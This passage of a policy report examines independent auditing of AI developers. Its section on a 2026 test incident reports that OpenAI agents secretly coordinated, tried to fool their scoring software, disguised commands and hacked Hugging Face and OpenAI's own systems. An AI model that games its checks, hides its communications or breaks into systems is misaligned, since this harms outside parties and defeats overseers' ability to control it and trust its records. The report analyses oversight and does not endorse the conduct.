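In the earlier example, a developer found on 1 March that an unreleased model could guide an untrained person through making a virus. An auditor of procedures who visits every January would arrive ten months later and mainly check whether the company had followed its own rules. An evaluator who tests models just before release would never see this one, and an investigator who responds to incidents would have no reason to come. An embedded evaluator could read the result the same day, and the news would get out if the evaluator was free to tell someone.

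An auditor with more access is more likely to discover a dangerous result. Suppose the developer has records of 200 tests, and one contains such a result. An auditor who reads 20 records at random has a 10% chance of finding it. In the earlier comparison of telling and staying silent, the developer preferred to tell once the chance of discovery passed 30%, so the auditor would have to read more than 60 records for the developer to prefer telling. These figures assume that the records available to the auditor cover every test.

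### The Hugging Face breach

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a large test of its models' hacking ability, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working alone on a task, and meant to keep them isolated. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, and on 11 July hundreds of them began a joint attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve, and had been looking for ways to cheat. Most of this activity had stopped by the end of 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried it out.

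OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

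The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. They expected the software to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

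About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands. These were small experiments that the researchers could easily spot, but they are a bad sign for auditing in general, because someone auditing an AI system has to worry that the model, as well as a manager, might have altered the records.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI responded by inviting them back twice and adding a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR estimates that the final data covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main message board. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have refused. But a report based only on the first visit would have used less than a quarter of the transcripts OpenAI eventually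 supplied.

### When OpenAI knew

The assessment did not establish when OpenAI learned that its agents were misbehaving. OpenAI limited the assessment to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation process.

Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but this doesn't establish when anyone noticed. If staff saw the boards in May, OpenAI knew about a warning sign roughly two months before the attack and kept testing. If they found the boards in August by searching old logs, this was another failure to notice, like the first 55 days of the Medicare case.

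Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and had administrator permissions on part of it by 19 July. This suggests that nobody able to stop them had understood the problem by 13 July, but the assessment didn't cover that break-in either.

In his letter of 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley wrote of "evidence that OpenAI knew" about rogue behaviour and let the tests continue, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site covering government technology. The METR assessment doesn't establish that. Hawley acknowledged that the assessment's scope was limited, and he asked OpenAI for a complete timeline.

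He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and that the researchers couldn't run that model themselves. Both points are true. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a broad description of the terms. It removed some context about how the model was trained and used, and allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

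The redactions probably did little damage to the findings, because METR states that the report notes any removal by OpenAI that was important to METR's conclusions. The lack of access to the model is a bigger loss. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution after the model had just attacked another company, but it meant that no outsider could test whether the model would do it again.

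### What a full investigation would need

In July, METR had described what a proper investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The table compares the access METR had in August with what answering some of the open questions would require.

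| Question | What the researchers had | What an answer would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI learn of the behaviour? | Conversations with nine researchers, mostly about the agents and the data | Monitoring alerts since May, records of who read them, staff messages, and interviews with security staff and executives |
| Would the model do it again? | Transcripts of what it had done | Permission to run it in a secure setting |
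| What in its training caused this? | Some information about the model, partly redacted | Training records and time for experiments |
| How far did the break-ins go? | No access, because OpenAI excluded the question | Server logs from OpenAI and the victims, including those after 13 July |

The first row matters most for deciding whether a developer concealed something, and it takes the least technical skill to answer. A lawyer with access to staff messages could answer it better than an AI researcher with a large collection of transcripts. Companies are least likely to volunteer this kind of evidence, since it can show that a named executive ignored a warning. Hawley asked for communications, incident records and OpenAI's agreements with the outside researchers. California may obtain similar material through its lawsuit.

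The assessment gave the public a far better account of what the agents did, but OpenAI still controlled the news. It chose to invite the researchers, and it excluded its own conduct from the scope of their assessment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Even an auditor with full access may not tell the truth, depending partly on who hires them. Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

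They worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the experiment changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured some of the same chimneys again, to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

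Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine matter in smoke). The repeat measurements put the true figure at about 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The reduction was modest, but the experiment did not change the pollution limits or the penalties for breaking them.

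An invented example shows why the old system produced false reports. Suppose an AI auditor expects $10 million in future fees from a developer, and an honest but unfavorable report makes it 80% likely that the developer will hire someone else. Honesty then costs the auditor $8 million on average. A false report would cost the auditor $50 million in penalties and lost business if discovered, but the chance of discovery is only 2%. The auditor therefore lies, because lying costs only $1 million on average.

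Assigning auditors at random removes the $8 million cost, because the developer can't choose a friendlier auditor next year. Repeat checks could solve the problem on their own, but only if they caught more than 16% of false reports.

Because the experiment changed every feature at once, it can't show how much each one contributed. Its design is also harder to copy in AI. Technicians can measure a chimney again in an afternoon, but two skilled teams may honestly disagree about whether a model can help make a virus. They can repeat a test only if the developer keeps a copy of the model as it was when first tested. Random assignment also achieves little if only two organisations can do the work, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors.

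### The White House accord

The scheme closest to taking effect has almost none of Gujarat's features. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

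CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day would give the auditor a month before the meeting. METR's three researchers took six days on site to examine part of one incident, so the committees will probably hear more about plans than findings at their first meetings.

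The accord's best feature is that the auditor reports to directors. If the auditor can speak to the committee without an executive present, the chief executive no longer controls everything the board hears. In 2022 OpenAI's directors apparently learned of an unapproved test from an employee in a hallway. An auditor with that access should have been able to tell them sooner.

Regulators gain much less from the accord, which appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. It also has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A company can therefore choose its auditor, pay it and share a bad report only with its board. Nobody has announced plans to assign auditors at random or repeat their tests.

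The government may add some checks later. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force that oversees federal AI policy, suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to say they have done their work, he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

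### Pledges to embed evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised closer access than the accord requires. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

Embedded evaluators could help most when the news is a dangerous test result, because they could learn of it before anyone decided what to report. But if the company has only pledged to host them, it can still choose the evaluator and end the arrangement. Their usefulness also depends on whom they may tell. If a contract lets an evaluator speak only to the safety team that ran the test, the regulator still depends on the developer to report the result.

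In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition of organisations called the voluntary commitments a step forward but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

### Bills that would make audits compulsory

Congress has several proposals, and they disagree about whether the outsiders should work for private organisations or for the government.

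| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Introduced in July; its Democratic sponsor has revised it |
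| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator, whose approval a model would need before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff embedded in the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators who find an "imminent enumerated risk" to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

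That condition is weaker than it sounds. In the example above, the auditor's normal fee is the same whether the report is good or bad, but the auditor still lies to keep the client. To remove that incentive, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator.

The draft also sets a high threshold for government action, requiring a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. An evaluator who learned about the virus model might decide that the risk wasn't imminent, since only engineers could use it. The draft would probably also have protected Anthropic in June, when Commerce suspended Fable 5 by letter. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the draft, Commerce would have to ask a judge to halt a model.

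The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides AI developers by size. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. Only very large ones would need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. Very large developers are those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by amuse on X that is mostly critical of the bill.

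The difference matters because developers write these frameworks themselves. If a framework doesn't require a biology test, an auditor who checks only for compliance won't fault the company for skipping it, but an organisation that judges whether the framework is adequate can object that the test is missing. It would also consider models in use inside the company, such as the virus model.

FRONTIER addresses some of Gujarat's problems. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a new Commerce Department official would license and oversee the verification organisations, and government auditors would examine the market each year for capacity and independence. That could catch an organisation that approves everything. But each developer would still hire its own assessor, and a yearly market review isn't the same as repeating a random sample of tests. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*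 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised version would add audits of AI self-improvement.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills and judges SAFE the strongest. Its evaluators would work for the government and test models before both internal and external deployment. Developers could neither choose them nor threaten to stop paying them. Of the three bills, this arrangement is the closest to what worked in Gujarat. Someone would still have to check the evaluators' work, because government inspectors can also be careless or too friendly with the companies they inspect. For example, an FAA supervisor let Southwest keep flying aircraft that had missed their checks.

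SAFE's main weakness is its timing. Commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

### State proposals

States have put more effort into reporting than auditing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

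California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some legal protection if a model injured someone. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

SB 813's reward could attract developers that would not otherwise volunteer for an audit. But it would also make certificates very valuable, and the private bodies that issue them could compete for business by making them easy to get. Factory auditors in Gujarat wrote false reports for similar reasons. AB 1405 would make it easier to identify bad auditors, though a public complaint system works poorly when only the developer and the auditor have seen the evidence.

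### Dependence on the company's goodwill

METR took no money from OpenAI and still reported a conflict of interest. Its work depends on good relationships with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. METR wrote that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. An organisation that admits this is probably more trustworthy than one that doesn't, but an auditor can lack independence even when the developer doesn't pay it.

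The small number of developers makes auditors more dependent on each client. An audit firm with 50 equal clients loses 2% of its revenue when one leaves, while a firm with five loses 20%. A law that requires developers to accept audits helps, because a developer that dislikes one report can't refuse all future audits.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, considers outside testing useful but doubts that it is enough. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Gujarat audits support her view, since the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish polluters. A paper she co-wrote also warns that audit rules can become "regulatory moats", meaning costs that large companies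 can bear but small competitors can't. FRONTIER's size thresholds reduce that problem.

### Leaks

Outside evaluators with full access to a company could leak its secrets. An embedded evaluator might learn how a developer trains its best model, information that rivals would pay a great deal for. OpenAI's inquiry into the Astra leak raised this worry because Ryan Greenblatt was the Redwood researcher on METR's team. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

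Whoever was right, the inquiry and the dismissals that followed will make employees more careful about talking to auditors. Formal rules about what an evaluator may see and whom staff may brief would protect both sides better than trust would.

Redaction also works better when someone with authority reads the full version. A developer could send the auditor's complete report to its board and a regulator, and publish a version without trade secrets. An official could then judge whether the missing passages were really about intellectual property. METR has told the public that the unexplained redactions in the Hugging Face assessment weren't important, but Hawley has no way to check.

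### Too few evaluators

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. If only three organisations qualified as assessors, and each spent nine months on one assessment at a time, they would finish four a year. Assessing one model from each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 18 months, by which time most of the models would be out of date.

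Governments are also short of people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US office that tests frontier models, has about a sixth of the funding and less than a third of the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, formerly CAISI's head of AI safety, is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. To carry out the SAFE AI Act, the government would need many more people like him.

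Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That protects companies from indefinite delays, but if the agency had too few staff to finish its reviews on time, dangerous models could get through.

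AI can do some of the reading. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If each of the 1,300 transcripts had 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The researchers therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

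Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and they often accepted the attackers' account of their own behaviour. METR found no case of lying but couldn't rule it out. Repeating the important parts of an analysis with another developer's model would be safer, but it would give a rival's system access to confidential transcripts.

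### Systems the auditor never sees

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a scheme that examines only models about to go on sale would have missed it. The MONITOR Act's approval process has this weakness if it starts only when a developer applies to release a model. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, responds to the attack but might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

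SAFE and FRONTIER both cover models in internal use, but an outsider can examine a model only if she knows it exists. If an embedded evaluator has a 90% chance of finding a dangerous result in any system she can see, but there is a 50% chance that the developer leaves the system off her list, the overall chance that she finds the result is 45%. Better testing can raise that to 50% at most, while a complete list would raise it to 90%.

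Auditors can use computing records to check a developer's list of its models. Suppose the developer's data centres log 100 units of computing in a quarter, and customers and declared models account for 85. The auditor can demand an explanation for the other 15. This should reveal a hidden training run for a large new model, but it won't reveal a copy of a declared model that staff have trained a little further on biology, because the extra training might use a tenth of a unit.

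To find such a copy, an evaluator would need to see where the company stores its model weights and which employees have opened them. She would also need to talk to those employees alone, and they would have to believe they wouldn't lose their jobs for answering her questions.
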